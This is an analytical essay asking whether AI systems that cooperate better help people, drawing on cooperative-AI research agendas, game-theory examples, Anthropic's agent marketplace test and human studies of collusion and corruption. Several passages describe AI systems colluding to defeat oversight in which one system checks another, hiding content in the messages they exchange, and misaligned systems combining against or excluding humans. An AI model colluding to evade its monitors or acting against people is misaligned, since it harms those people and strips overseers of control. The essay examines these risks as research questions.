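# Is it good for people if AI systems get better at cooperating with one another?

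## What does better cooperation among AI systems mean, and who can gain or lose from it?

AI systems cooperate when they act together in a way that leaves each one better off by its own objectives. In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) proposed a field of AI research that would help people, machines and organisations find ways to improve their joint welfare. "Welfare" here means how far the participants achieve their aims, and Dafoe and colleagues do not ask whether those aims are good. The definition also leaves out outsiders, the people whom an arrangement affects but who have no part in it.

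AI systems already negotiate deals with one another. Anthropic's *Project Deal* describes a marketplace that the company ran for a week in its San Francisco office, where its AI model Claude acted for both buyers and sellers. Each of the 69 participating employees had a budget of $100, and Claude first interviewed them about what they would sell, what they wanted, their target prices and their preferred haggling style, according to ForkLog's *Anthropic tests an AI‑agent marketplace*. The agents then negotiated without human intervention. They closed 186 deals covering more than 500 items, worth over $4,000 in total, according to the Brazilian magazine Exame's *Duas IAs podem fechar um acordo sozinhas?* (2026).

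Each employee in that market was a principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf an AI agent acts, and each agent was a delegate. If the agents understood their principals' wishes, each deal left both principals better off. But the gains were uneven. Agents running on Claude Opus closed about two more deals on average than those on the weaker Claude Haiku, and in some comparisons they got better prices for the same kind of item. According to Exame, the participants did not always notice the difference.

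### Two prisoners and the public

Agents can fail to cooperate even when they would all gain by it. The standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Police hold two suspects in separate rooms, with enough evidence to convict them of a minor offence but not of the serious crime. Each can stay silent or testify against the other. *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) uses the following payoffs. The first prisoner's payoff is listed first, and higher numbers are better for the prisoner who receives them.

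| | Second prisoner stays silent | Second prisoner testifies |
|---|---|---|
| **First prisoner stays silent** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **First prisoner testifies** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the second prisoner stays silent, the first gets 4 by testifying and 3 by staying silent. If the second testifies, the first gets 1 by testifying and 0 by staying silent. The first prisoner therefore does better by testifying whatever the second does, and the same is true for the second. Both testify and get 1 each, although they would have gotten 3 each if both had stayed silent. Moving from 1 each to 3 each would be a Pareto improvement, a change that makes at least one party better off and none worse off. An outcome is on the Pareto frontier if no Pareto improvement on it is possible.

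The dilemma is one example of a mixed-motive situation, in which the parties' interests partly agree and partly conflict. Such situations are common. There are 144 distinct games for two players with two options each, if games are distinguished only by how the players rank the four outcomes, and Dafoe and colleagues point out that the overwhelming majority contain some common interest. Pure conflict is even rarer with three players, because some pair can usually cooperate, "if only against the third player".

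Game theorists know several ways out of the trap, and some of them suit software better than people. The best known is repetition. Suppose the two play round after round, and a payoff one round later is worth only a fraction γ of the same payoff now. Each stays silent until the other testifies, then testifies in every later round. Staying silent is then worth 3/(1 − γ) in total. Testifying now brings 4 in this round and 1 in each later round, which is worth 4 + γ/(1 − γ). Staying silent is worth at least as much as testifying whenever γ is at least one third, so two players who care enough about the future can both keep silent.

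Players can also cooperate when there is only one round. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe a version in which each player hands the decision to a computer program, and each program can read the other's code. One very short program cooperates if the other program is identical to it and otherwise defects. If both players submit this program, each gets 3, and a player who switches to any other program faces defection and gets at most 1. This is fragile, because even a trivial difference in the code leads to defection. Oesterheld's more robust program cooperates unconditionally with a small probability, and the rest of the time it simulates the opponent and copies its move. AI agents with published code could perhaps inspect each other's decision-making in this way, which people cannot do.

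The table leaves out the public, which wants the crime solved. Anything that helps the two prisoners avoid betraying each other works against the detectives. If the public loses an amount *s* when both stay silent, and the prisoners gain 2 each, the total across all three parties rises when *s* is below 4 and falls when it is above. Adding up payoffs across people is contestable, but some such weighing is hard to avoid. Once the public counts as a party, the move to silence is no longer a Pareto improvement for any *s* above zero, because it leaves the public worse off.

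Outsiders can also gain when AI systems cooperate, as in a game with similar incentives that Conitzer and Oesterheld describe. Two AI agents jointly provide a service, each choosing a quality level from 0 to 7, and the service is only as good as its weaker part. Each agent's score is the overall quality, which is also the service's value to its human users, plus a bonus of 4 for whichever agent chose the lower level. If they tie, they split the bonus. When both choose 7, each scores 9. Either agent can raise its score to 10 by dropping to 6, and the other then has reason to go lower still. In the only equilibrium, both choose 0. The users, who are not players in the game, would be far better off if the agents could cooperate.

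Whether people should want AI agents to cooperate depends on how the cooperation affects those outside it, not just on the agents' own payoffs. Conitzer and Oesterheld acknowledge in a footnote that people do not want AI agents to cooperate in every setting, and that researchers could study many of the same questions with the aim of preventing cooperation.

### Being able to cooperate and being inclined to

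"Better at cooperating" can mean more capable of cooperating or more willing to cooperate. A cooperative capability is a skill that helps agents reach joint gains. Dafoe and colleagues discuss understanding other agents, communicating with them and making credible commitments, along with the institutions that support these skills. A cooperative disposition is a preference or habit that makes an agent more willing to cooperate, such as patience or an absence of spite. An agent can have a skill without being disposed to use it. For example, it may be able to deceive a counterpart but have no tendency to do so.

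Agents that are willing to cooperate can still fail for lack of skill. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), Hammond, Chan and colleagues trained one language model on the American rule that drivers pull over to the right for an ambulance and another on an Indian rule that they pull over to the left. Both models aimed to clear the road, but they failed in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the special training. The models were old versions of GPT-3.5, but newer agents also have trouble cooperating. *CooperBench* (2026) reports that coding agents working together did much worse than a single agent with the same total workload. Hammond and colleagues expect failures among agents with a common goal to diminish as AI systems grow more capable in general. They do not expect the same where the agents' aims conflict with one another or with what people want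 from them, and they write that greater capability may make outcomes worse in those cases.

Dispositions are harder to judge, partly because a generous agent can leave its principal worse off. Anthropic ran a later test in which employees' agents traded books. The Bangladeshi newspaper Prothom Alo's *মানুষের মতো দর–কষাকষি করতে এআই এজেন্টকে প্রশিক্ষণ দিচ্ছে অ্যানথ্রপিক* reports that agents told to bargain hard got slightly better deals, while cooperative ones sometimes accepted books their owners liked less so that everyone would get something. The Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds research in this area, tries to distinguish cooperativeness from altruism for a related reason. An agent that cooperates in every Prisoner's Dilemma, however the other side behaves, is easy to exploit, and the foundation's *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Propensities* argues that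 few people would deploy one. It also notes that the same trait can help or harm, since a readiness to punish may hold an agreement together or start a feud.

Testing AI agents on the Prisoner's Dilemma is a poor way to learn their dispositions. Cecilia Elena Tilli argues this in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*. The game is famous and probably appears in the training data, small changes of wording alter what models do, and a model may detect that it is being tested. An agent that is bad at pursuing any goal may also look cooperative only because it has not worked out how to exploit the other player. Tilli would rather researchers measured traits one at a time and established how each affects the outcome when agents interact.

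Measures of skill have a different gap. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) treats cooperative intelligence as the ability to secure mutual gains with many different partners in many different environments. It tests agents only in settings where they do well by taking up chances for mutual gain, which is a sensible way to isolate the skill. But the two prisoners would also deserve a high score, because the score is evidence of what an agent can do for itself and its partners, not of how it affects anyone else.

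### Whom the agents serve, and who pays

An agent is aligned if it tries to do what its principal wants, and misaligned if it pursues something else. Dafoe and colleagues call the relation between a principal and an agent a "vertical" problem and relations among several principals "horizontal" ones. Solving the vertical problem does not solve the horizontal one. Hammond and colleagues give the example of an AI assistant that books a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can decide later and cancel the rest. The assistant serves its user but makes it harder for everyone else to get a table. If all the diners' assistants could agree to hold one booking each, the other diners and the restaurants would benefit, so cooperation among the assistants would fix a harm that aligning each one with its user does not.

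In other cases the agreement itself is the harm, as when the pricing agents of rival shops keep prices high together. This is usually called collusion. Hammond and colleagues define AI collusion as unwanted cooperation between AI systems. Their definition is deliberately looser than the older one from economics and law, which is secretive cooperation between some parties at the expense of others. It may be hard to ascribe an intention to collude to a simple trading algorithm, and the legal line between explicit and tacit collusion may not hold for agents whose communication looks nothing like ours. Their definition also covers agents that have no rivalry to overcome because they already share a goal, if that goal is not what people want. The victims of collusion may therefore include the agents' own principals. Some proposals for keeping AI safe have one system check another's work, and they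 fail if the two systems collude.

*Back-fire Risks*, a unit of the Cooperative AI Foundation's online course, says there is no clear-cut technical distinction between collusion and the cooperation that people welcome. Two delivery agents that promise to stay off each other's roads may exchange the same sort of messages, and rely on the same sort of commitment, as two pricing agents that promise not to undercut each other. The two cases differ in who is harmed. Hammond and colleagues account for this in their classification by first asking whether people want the agents to cooperate or compete. Without that question, their classification would give odd results, because they use "conflict" for any outcome of a mixed-motive situation that falls short of the Pareto frontier. By that standard, two prisoners who testify against each other are in conflict, even though most people would welcome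 their testimony.

To judge whether better cooperation is good for people, we therefore have to consider the welfare of three groups. Principals usually gain when their delegates reach a deal, though perhaps unequally, as happened to the owners of the weaker agents in Project Deal, whether or not they noticed. Outsiders may gain or lose. The third group is people who face misaligned AI systems that pursue their own ends and serve nobody. When these systems cooperate, no principal gains to offset the harm to others, and the systems may benefit little from cooperating with people. The AI Safety Book's *Cooperation* suggests one reason, which is that humans may take much longer than AIs to return a favour. The same person can belong to more than one group, for example as a principal in her own deals and an outsider to her neighbour's.

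### Not knowing whether the effect is good or bad

Most disagreements about research funding are about how much good a project will do, but here it is unclear whether the work does more good than harm. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a project to make agents better negotiators does 10 units of good if the agents turn out to serve people and 30 units of harm if they do not. If *p* is the probability that they serve people, the expected effect is 10*p* − 30(1 − *p*), which is positive only if *p* exceeds three quarters. A funder who is unsure whether the good is 10 units or 5 can start small and expand later, but adjusting the budget will not help if the funder does not know whether *p* is above three quarters, because more money increases the possible harm as well as the possible benefit.

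Researchers in the field have treated this question as open from early on. Dafoe and colleagues note that cooperative capability can be used to exclude and coerce, and they ask when increasing it leads to a net gain for society and when to a net loss. The Cooperative AI Foundation warns that the ability that lets an agent commit to a fair agreement also lets it commit to a threat. In *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Capabilities*, the foundation asks applicants for rigorous arguments about whether the capabilities they study are desirable in AI systems at all.

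The course unit on back-fire risks recommends differential progress, which means advancing protective or beneficial technologies ahead of dangerous ones. For example, the number of road deaths depends partly on whether seat belts or faster engines arrive first. The unit also advises researchers to consult safety-minded colleagues before pursuing or publishing risky work, since they often cannot undo a publication. The Cooperative AI Foundation concedes that nobody has a clear answer yet about which parts of cooperative AI are protective. The Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* nevertheless invites proposals on large populations of interacting agents, including ways to detect unexpected dangerous behaviour.

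## What did the first research agendas say about the harms of cooperation?

Three research agendas on AI systems that deal with one another appeared between December 2019 and December 2020. All three acknowledged that work on cooperation could do harm, but they differed on what the harms might be and who might suffer them.

Jesse Clifton wrote the earliest agenda for the Center on Long-Term Risk, which tries to reduce s-risks, or risks of suffering on an astronomically large scale. The Center's researchers think some of the largest s-risks come from agents that cause suffering deliberately, for instance to carry out a threat. Clifton's agenda is therefore about preventing failures of cooperation among AI systems powerful enough to change the world as much as the industrial revolution did. The failures he means are destructive conflict, coercion, and traps like the Prisoner's Dilemma.

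### Promises and threats

Much of Clifton's agenda concerns credible commitment, the ability to bind oneself in a way that others believe. In one of his examples, two countries dispute a territory and agree on each side's chance of winning a war over it. They could avoid the losses of war by giving the territory to the winner of a random draw with the same odds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the territory is worth 100, the first country has a 60 per cent chance of winning a war, and each side loses 20 by fighting. War is then worth 40 to the first country and 20 to the second, while the draw is worth 60 and 40. Both gain from the draw only if the loser gives up the territory, so they need a way to commit to the result.

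The first country could also use commitment to make a threat. Suppose it binds itself to fight unless the draw gives it a 75 per cent chance. The second country now expects 25 from agreeing and 20 from fighting, so it agrees, and the first gains 15 while the second loses 15. Without the binding commitment, the second country could have ignored the threat, since the first would also rather accept the fair draw than fight. But if the second country has also bound itself to fight unless it gets a 55 per cent chance, no draw can satisfy both demands and the two go to war. Clifton worries about races to commit first and compares them to the game of Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and each wants to be the first to visibly throw out the steering wheel.

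His section on the downsides of the research (2.5) is one short paragraph. He writes that better understanding of commitment might make threats more effective and more likely. He adds that naive use of idealised models of rationality may do more harm than good, as critics have said of some formal work on Cold War strategy. Elsewhere he notes that greater transparency could help or hurt. It could let a country discover a rival's doomsday device before it is finished, but it could also give a driver in a game of chicken more reason to throw out the steering wheel, because the other driver would see it happen.

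In all these cases the harm comes from agents failing to agree or from one agent extorting another. Clifton does propose case studies of ransomware, hostage-taking and extortion rackets that might include the damage to third parties. But in his section on downsides he does not consider that AI systems might cooperate with one another in ways that harm people. The focus on conflict also affects his view of how power should be distributed. He writes that a single dominant actor is at first sight preferable, because it would have nobody to fight, though he doubts that the full analysis is so simple. Someone who feared that AI systems would combine against people would probably not start with a preference for a single dominant actor.

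### Coordination that leaves people out

Critch and Krueger (2020) considered whether AI systems might coordinate too well in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*. They examined twenty-nine directions for AI research with human extinction in mind and discussed possible side effects of each. They kept the directions that might do harm, because dropping them would have left "a very empty document".

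Critch and Krueger worry that developers will use research on agents that can read each other's source code, such as programs that cooperate in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, to help AI systems coordinate with one another, without comparable methods for coordination between AI systems and people. People could then be left out of productive work and lose their economic power and eventually their skills. In discussing the search for rigorous models of how groups of agents coordinate, they also warn of "runaway coordination schemes" and suggest that protocols in which a human can serve as one of the agents may be considerably safer. They did not think the methods of the time were well suited to including people.

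Critch and Krueger also describe how exclusion from the economy could end in extinction. Idealistic founders set up autonomous corporations to make finance or manufacturing more efficient. Other autonomous corporations move into mining, drilling and forestry and supply the first ones with raw materials. If the corporations can eventually sustain and expand an economy by trading among themselves, people have nothing left to bargain with. Side effects such as waste and resource use could then make the Earth unlivable for humans, who need a much narrower range of conditions than machines do. No single company would have built the whole system, so perhaps nobody would have taken charge of its safety. The one way out that Critch and Krueger allow for also depends on cooperation among machines, because the leading corporations would have to coordinate to provide people with social assistance and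 environmental protection.

Critch and Krueger also worry about conflict. They write that a war between AI systems could make the Earth unlivable, while an unexpected coalition could take away humanity's power. A group of cooperating systems might even bargain collectively with states. They hope that researchers will learn to detect and classify relationships between AI systems. Powerful systems might restrain one another if those relationships prove manageable, but if they prove too complex, researchers could advise governments to allow at most one very powerful system, or none. Clifton had seen an advantage in a single dominant actor because it would prevent fights, while Critch and Krueger arrive at a similar option because many systems at once would be difficult to oversee.

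In their report, they describe the side effects as things that might happen but do not say how likely any of this is. They also decline to rank the research directions and set aside most harms short of extinction. The report explains how coordination among AI systems might exclude people, but it is little help in deciding whether a particular project is worth the risk.

### Exclusion, coercion and competition

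Dafoe and colleagues discussed the more ordinary harms in December 2020, in about three pages near the end of their agenda. They listed three kinds: exclusion and collusion, coercive skills that agents pick up as a by-product, and the dependence of cooperation on coercion and competition.

**Exclusion and collusion.** A group whose members cooperate better can do more harm to everyone else. Cryptocurrencies, the dark web and its reputation systems help criminals work together. Interest groups engage in rent seeking, joining forces to transfer wealth to themselves without producing more. A country that becomes more cohesive may become more dangerous to its rivals. Dafoe and colleagues call cooperation collusion when it undermines competition that benefits others. Competition can reward effort, bring private information to light and direct resources to good uses. They argue that this is why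 productive societies forbid students to share answers in an exam, firms to coordinate their prices, and journal reviewers to ask authors for payment. They also cite economists and legal scholars who argue that AI pricing may increase the risk of collusion even when firms do not communicate.

Most of these harms would remain if the group admitted a few more members, because the group's gains come largely from outsiders' losses. This limits the remedy that Critch and Krueger suggest, a protocol with room for a human participant. Such a protocol does little for a cartel's customers if the human participant owns one of the firms.

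**Coercive skills.** Dafoe and colleagues define coercion as trying to get something from another party through threats or force. They note that cooperation at least benefits those who take part, while coercion may not. Clifton had worried mainly about commitment, but Dafoe and colleagues extend the worry to all four of the capabilities they want to advance. An agent that understands others can find their weaknesses. An agent that has learned to send messages others accept as honest, and to tell honesty from deception in the messages it receives, has learned much of what it needs to deceive. Knowing how to design institutions may help someone secure obedience or make an institution serve a narrow group.

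**Cooperation can depend on coercion and competition.** People often cooperate because they would suffer for breaking an agreement. In a legal contract, for example, each party agrees in advance to be punished for a breach. Some coercion is also widely approved of, as when a parent physically stops a child from running into the road. Competition between groups may have been one of the greatest drivers of cooperative skill in biological and cultural evolution. It could also be a good way to train AI agents, because rivals that improve together keep setting each other harder problems. But agents trained this way would probably also get better at rivalry and coercion. This is perhaps the most awkward item on the list for researchers, since it may not be possible to produce the cooperative skill without the others.

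Dafoe and colleagues look for skills that favour cooperation over coercion. One candidate is cheap talk, meaning messages that bind nobody and that the sender loses nothing by sending. An agent can ignore such messages if listening would not benefit it, so they are hard to use for coercion. Another candidate is multilateral commitment, such as a contract, as opposed to a commitment that one party makes alone. In the territory example, the promise to honour the draw binds both countries, whereas the demand for a 75 per cent chance binds only the country that makes it. Whether these skills favour cooperation is an open question in their agenda, as is their hypothesis that large and widely shared gains in cooperative skill tend to be good on balance.

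In almost all the examples in their section on downsides, some people gain at the expense of others. Criminals profit from the dark web, and firms profit from higher prices. The section does not discuss whether AI agents serve their principals. The machine economy that Critch and Krueger describe is different because it could go on trading after it had stopped benefiting any human.

### Robustly valuable?

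In a 2021 overview of its work, the Center on Long-Term Risk made a stronger claim for cooperation, calling efforts to make powerful systems more cooperative "robustly valuable" to anyone who hopes to influence the long-run future. It cited the agendas by Critch and Krueger and by Dafoe and colleagues as examples of work with motives other than reducing s-risk.

The Center's reasons concern conflict, which at a catastrophic scale could destroy civilisation directly, make other disasters more likely, or waste so many resources that civilisation falls far short of its potential. People with very different values therefore have good reason to want less conflict. This does not show that more cooperativeness is good in general, and both agendas the Center cites warn of cases in which it would not be. The citations are evidence that people with other aims care about the subject, but much weaker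 evidence that more cooperativeness is good in every case.

By then the Center's researchers had made some progress on Clifton's worry about threats. Caspar Oesterheld and Tobias Baumann had developed the idea of a surrogate goal, which an agent adopts so that others will threaten it instead of what the agent really cares about. The Center's example is the goal of preventing anyone from pressing a certain harmless button. If the agent responds to threats against the button as it would to threats against its real goal, an extortionist can do just as well by threatening the button. If the threat is carried out, the only result is a pressed button. The Center says it doesn't understand the method well enough to judge how promising it is. Even if it works, it protects agents from each other's threats but doesn't help people who face agents that agree with one another too easily.

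The omission matters most for another of the Center's aims, which was for AI systems to stay motivated to avoid catastrophic failures of cooperation even if they turned out to be misaligned in other ways. Such systems might avoid a war, but they might also find it easier to act together against people. The overview does not weigh these possibilities against each other.

Clifton and two co-authors acknowledged the problem in 2022, in a footnote to a series of essays about when technical work on AI conflict would make a difference. They granted that better cooperation might make AI systems better at colluding at the expense of humans. They left the analysis of such downsides outside the scope of the series but said that an overall assessment of the research should include it. This is reasonable, but it means their argument can show at most that the work would have an effect, not whether the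 effect would be good for people. In another footnote, they explain that cooperative AI aims to help agents cooperate with their preferences held fixed, not to make them care about others. If so, the value of the work to people depends heavily on those preferences.

### From side remark to main risk

By 2025 collusion had become a main concern. Hammond and colleagues treat it as one of three main ways in which systems of many agents can fail, alongside conflict and miscoordination, in which agents fail to work together despite sharing a goal. They say their report differs from earlier agendas in covering undesirable cooperation. The difference is one of emphasis, since Dafoe and colleagues had briefly discussed collusion four years earlier. Researchers already in the field helped make this change. Clifton co-wrote the 2025 report, as did Edward Hughes, Joel Leibo and Kate Larson, who had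 worked on the earlier agenda with Dafoe.

Hammond and colleagues add rivalry between AI systems to the earlier list of useful rivalries, which covered exams, markets and journals. Developers hope to make AI systems safer by training them against adversaries or by having one system oversee another, and collusion between the systems could defeat both methods. Together, the systems might also acquire capabilities or goals that none of them has alone. While Dafoe and colleagues mostly raised questions about when cooperation does harm, Hammond and colleagues propose research on better ways to detect collusion, ways to prevent it, and tests of which safety methods would survive it. One preventive idea is to make sellers choose from a coarser set of prices, which can obstruct collusion. Another is to reword the messages that AI systems send each other, keeping the meaning but disrupting any hidden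 content.

They report that most work on AI collusion at the time was speculative or showed it only in simple settings, and that even fewer studies proposed ways to prevent it. Their own report also has more examples of conflict than of collusion. They mark five of its thirteen case studies as examples of conflict and two as examples of collusion.

The Cooperative AI Foundation now teaches these concerns in its course for newcomers. As of April 2026, the unit on research that can backfire assigns both Clifton's short section on downsides and the chapter on collusion by Hammond and colleagues. Besides commitment, the unit covers other capabilities that can be both useful and harmful. Theory of mind, the ability to reason about others' mental and emotional states, helps agents to cooperate and also to manipulate. Sanctioning, or strategic punishment, upholds social norms but can also be used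 for extortion. The foundation generally holds that essentially every capability that gives an agent influence over others can contribute to both safety and risk.

It also connects the danger to alignment, which neither Clifton's section on downsides nor the one by Dafoe and colleagues had done. A misaligned system would be much more dangerous if it were good at influencing others, so the foundation advises great care in advancing such capabilities until people are confident they have solved alignment. In a 45-minute exercise at the end of the unit, students go back through the papers from earlier in the course, look for ways the research could do harm, and try to find one with no such risk.

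## Does making every agent a better cooperator help on balance?

After listing ways cooperation can do harm, Dafoe and colleagues proposed a working assumption called the "Hypothesis that Broad Cooperative Competence is Beneficial". It holds that large increases in cooperative skill tend to raise welfare on balance if many parties share in them. If this is true, researchers can work on almost any cooperative skill and need only make sure that the results spread widely.

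Dafoe and colleagues give three arguments for the hypothesis. First, cooperation by definition benefits those who take part, while harm to outsiders is a secondary effect. Second, when everyone gets better at coercion, the gains mostly cancel out. Third, larger and more inclusive groups have tended to prevail in evolution and history. None of these arguments is specific to AI, so human history is a reasonable place to start testing them.

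### What a group gains and what it costs others

The definition guarantees that the participants gain, but it puts no limit on what others lose. Dafoe and colleagues find it plausible that the gains will often outweigh the losses if skill is widely spread, though this depends on the social context. Knack (2002) was more cautious in *Social Capital, Growth, and Poverty*, a survey of research on whether trust and association make countries richer. He thought we can predict only that cooperation within a group will help its own members. American sugar producers, for example, don't want to hurt consumers, but they lobby for import quotas that raise their own profits at consumers' expense.

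The losses can be much larger than the gains. Knack takes this point from Mancur Olson's *The Rise and Decline of Nations* (1982), which argues that interest groups hold back economic growth. The smaller the share of society a group includes, the more damage it will accept for a given gain. If a group earns a share *s* of the national income and bears the same share of any loss to the economy, a policy that brings the group *G* and costs the country *L* is worth lobbying for whenever *G* is greater than *sL*. A group with half the national income will therefore accept a cost to the country of up to twice its own gain, while a group with one per cent will accept up to a hundred times its gain.

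Giving everyone the same skill does not solve this problem. Suppose a country consists of a hundred equal groups, and each can win 1 unit for itself by lobbying for a policy that costs the country 50. The cost is split evenly, so each group pays half a unit for its own policy and comes out ahead. But if all hundred lobby, each wins 1 and pays 50, and each group ends up 49 units worse off than if nobody had organised. The groups face a Prisoner's Dilemma with one another because the members within each group cooperate well.

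Better cooperators might see the problem and agree to stop lobbying, but an agreement among a hundred groups is harder to reach than an agreement within one of them. The effect of a general rise in cooperative skill therefore depends on whether it helps with agreement among groups as much as with agreement within them.

### Trusting strangers and joining groups

The political scientist Robert Putnam was more hopeful about groups than Olson. He thought that people who join associations learn habits of cooperation that they carry into their dealings with non-members. Knack and Keefer (1997) tested both views in *Does Social Capital Have an Economic Payoff?*, using the World Values Surveys, which polled about a thousand people in each of several dozen countries.

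Across 29 market economies, every 12-percentage-point increase in the share of people who agreed that "most people can be trusted" went with about one percentage point of faster annual income growth. This is a large difference, since Norway and Brazil were more than 54 points apart on that question. The survey answers also seem to reflect how people behave. In countries with more trust, people returned more of the wallets that *Reader's Digest* had "lost" on purpose, with a correlation of 0.67.

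Group membership did not show the same benefit. Knack and Keefer counted how many of ten types of organisation people belonged to in 26 economies. Membership had no relation to growth and a negative relation to investment. To test whether good and bad effects were cancelling out, they separated the groups likely to lobby, such as trade unions and professional associations, from religious, youth and cultural groups. Neither kind had a significant relation to growth.

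These results do not settle the dispute between Putnam and Olson. Knack points out that the survey categories were very broad. A social club whose members all come from one class or ethnic group may teach them to trust only each other, and a trade association that lobbies may also enforce honest dealing in its trade. The link between trust and growth is a correlation across a small number of countries, and one study of 17 rich countries found that productivity grew more slowly where trust was higher. Knack and Keefer report that trust is higher where institutions restrain predatory rulers, so some of the apparent benefit of trust may come from those institutions.

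Knack argues that a country benefits most clearly from trust between two residents picked at random, and that trust within a family or an ethnic group may even erode it. He cites a study by La Porta and colleagues in which large firms made up more of the economy in countries where people trusted strangers, and less of it where they trusted their families more. Dafoe and colleagues use "broad" to describe how many parties are skilled at cooperating, but the human evidence suggests that the number of others each party is willing to cooperate with matters at least as much.

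### Chess clubs and the Nazi Party

Cooperation that harms nobody at the time can later help a group that does great harm. *Bowling for Fascism* (Satyanath, Voigtländer and Voth, 2017) compared the number of clubs and associations in 229 German towns and cities in the 1920s with records of people joining the Nazi Party. Between 1925 and January 1933, an estimated 35 of every 1,000 inhabitants joined in towns with an above-median number of clubs per person, compared with 28 in the other towns. The link also held for civic clubs alone, such as those for chess, hiking, music and animal breeding, so military clubs full of likely recruits don't fully explain it.

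Satyanath and colleagues think that party members used the clubs to spread their message and win people's confidence. In support, they found that existing members brought in new ones faster in towns with more clubs, especially in the early years when the party was small. The party also averaged 3.4 per cent of the vote across the towns studied in the 1928 election, and it won almost 0.9 percentage points more where club density was one standard deviation higher.

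Towns with many clubs may have differed in other ways, so Satyanath and colleagues controlled for population and for the shares of Catholics and blue-collar workers. They also traced the differences in club life to the years around 1848, when local officials lifted restrictions on assembly in different ways, and to democratic associations whose ideals had little in common with Nazism. When they compare towns only with others in the same German state, the effect falls by about half and is only marginally significant. They consider this a conservative test because some of the restrictions had varied by state.

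The effect of the clubs also depended on the government. Satyanath and colleagues divided the German states other than Prussia into those with more and less stable governments. They found a strong link between clubs and party entry in the less stable states and practically none in the more stable ones. The link was also weak in Prussia, where the government cracked down on paramilitary groups and for long periods stopped Hitler from speaking. The comparisons outside Prussia rest on about fifty towns in each group. If they are right, the clubs were not inherently beneficial or harmful.

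### A bribe is also cooperation

*Corruption, Cooperation, and the Evolution of Prosocial Institutions* (Muthukrishna, 2018) describes corruption as small-scale cooperation that undermines cooperation on a larger scale. A leader who gives his daughter a government contract is cooperating with his family at the expense of the state. A bribe, too, is a deal that suits both parties.

Muthukrishna and three colleagues studied bribery using a public goods game. In his example, ten players each receive $10 and can put any of it into a common pool, which the organiser triples and divides equally. If everyone puts in everything, each goes home with $30, but a player who keeps her $10 while the other nine contribute everything gets $37. Contributions usually dwindle as players discover this. One remedy, which works well even in large groups, is to make one player a leader who can tax the others and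 punish those who contribute too little.

The researchers then changed the version with a leader by letting players offer the leader money, which the leader could accept instead of punishing them. Contributions to the pool fell by 25 per cent. The players were members of the public in Canada, some of them immigrants, and the leader changed every round so that nobody could build a reputation.

Giving leaders more power to punish had opposite effects in the two versions of the game. Without bribery, stronger leaders raised contributions when the pool's returns were low. With bribery, strong leaders had about twice the odds of accepting a bribe as weak ones, and in the low-return games they enriched themselves at the other players' expense.

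Revealing everything leaders did raised contributions only if the leaders were strong or returns from the pool were high, and never to the level of the game without bribery. If leaders were weak and returns were low, it made no difference. Revealing only how much the leader had contributed made things worse, perhaps because players saw how little that was.

Muthukrishna argues that small-scale cooperation is easier to sustain because family ties and returned favours are enough to support it. Cooperation among strangers also needs shared norms and working institutions. If a new cooperative skill is easiest to use among a few familiar partners, the lobbies in the country of a hundred groups will benefit from it before anyone negotiates a truce between them.

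### When coercive skills fail to cancel out

Dafoe and colleagues compare coercive skill to chess, where two players who train equally hard win about as often as before. But gains in cooperative skill add up, and people have reason to help others become better cooperators.

Making agents better cooperators can leave one side worse off if only the other side becomes a better bargainer. Suppose two parties share a gain of 10 equally, and better cooperative skills raise the total to 14. If their bargaining skills improve equally, each gets 7. But if only one side becomes a better bargainer and takes 80 per cent, the other side gets 2.8, less than the 5 it had before, even though the total has grown.

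This is a serious difficulty when the skills belong to AI systems. They could all improve at the same rate, gaining no advantage over one another but gaining one over people who deal with them unaided. For the hypothesis to apply to people, they would have to share in the improvement, for example through delegates as capable as anyone else's. People also wouldn't always want to help the other side cooperate. For example, a shopper gains if a shop becomes better at cooperating with her, but may lose if it becomes better at cooperating with other shops.

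Destructive skills are a further problem. Dafoe and colleagues concede that their argument works best for coercion that only redistributes wealth, but they think deterrence will often limit destructive coercion, as with nuclear weapons. Deterrence does not help in Clifton's example of two countries that have bound themselves to incompatible demands. The nuclear example is also a single case, and it is subject to survivorship bias, because there might be few people left to study it if deterrence had failed completely.

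### What the winners can tell us

The historical argument begins with the major transitions in evolution, in which single cells joined into multicellular organisms, individuals formed colonies, and some primates built human societies. Dafoe and colleagues see the same trend in culture, from tribes to cities to ever larger states and global trade. They suggest that better cooperative skills will, on the whole, favour large, inclusive groups over small parasitic ones.

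One weakness is that we mostly see the groups that survived. We count a state that grew by conquest as a success for large-scale cooperation, but the peoples it destroyed are missing from the count. Growth is also weak evidence of welfare, whether for a group's members or for outsiders. Cells lost much of their independence when they became parts of bodies. Other primates had no part in human society, and many have lost their forests to it. If AI systems went through a similar transition, people might be in the position of those primates.

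The argument also depends on rivalry between groups, which Dafoe and colleagues see as a plausible driver of all these transitions. Rivalry can make members of a group cooperate more by giving them a common enemy. Knack notes that when one ethnic group attacks another, ties within the victimised group generally grow stronger. A history of this kind shows that cooperative groups beat less cooperative ones, but not that they treat outsiders well or how they would behave with no rivals left.

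Large groups might also form without any contest between them. *An evolutionary advantage of cooperation* (2015) models groups whose members gain just by pooling risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an organism's resources either double or halve each season with equal probability. An organism on its own has no long-run growth, because the doublings and halvings cancel out. If two such organisms pool what they have after every season and split it equally, their resources double a quarter of the time, halve a quarter of the time, and grow by 25 per cent the other half of the time. Their long-run growth is then about 12 per cent a season, and no third party has to lose for them to achieve it.

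The model answers the objection about rivalry by explaining why organisms that share outgrow similar ones that don't, but it doesn't cover what happens when the sharers need outsiders' food. A speculative paper, *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* (2024), extends the evolutionary argument to superintelligent AI, predicting that it will face much the same pressure to cooperate as organisms and societies do. The paper also predicts that cooperation increases with wealth. One piece of evidence comes from games in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing. People reject low offers less often when the sum is larger. But some of the same studies found that proposers also offer a smaller share of larger sums, so the players reach more deals on less equal terms.

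### From people to AI agents

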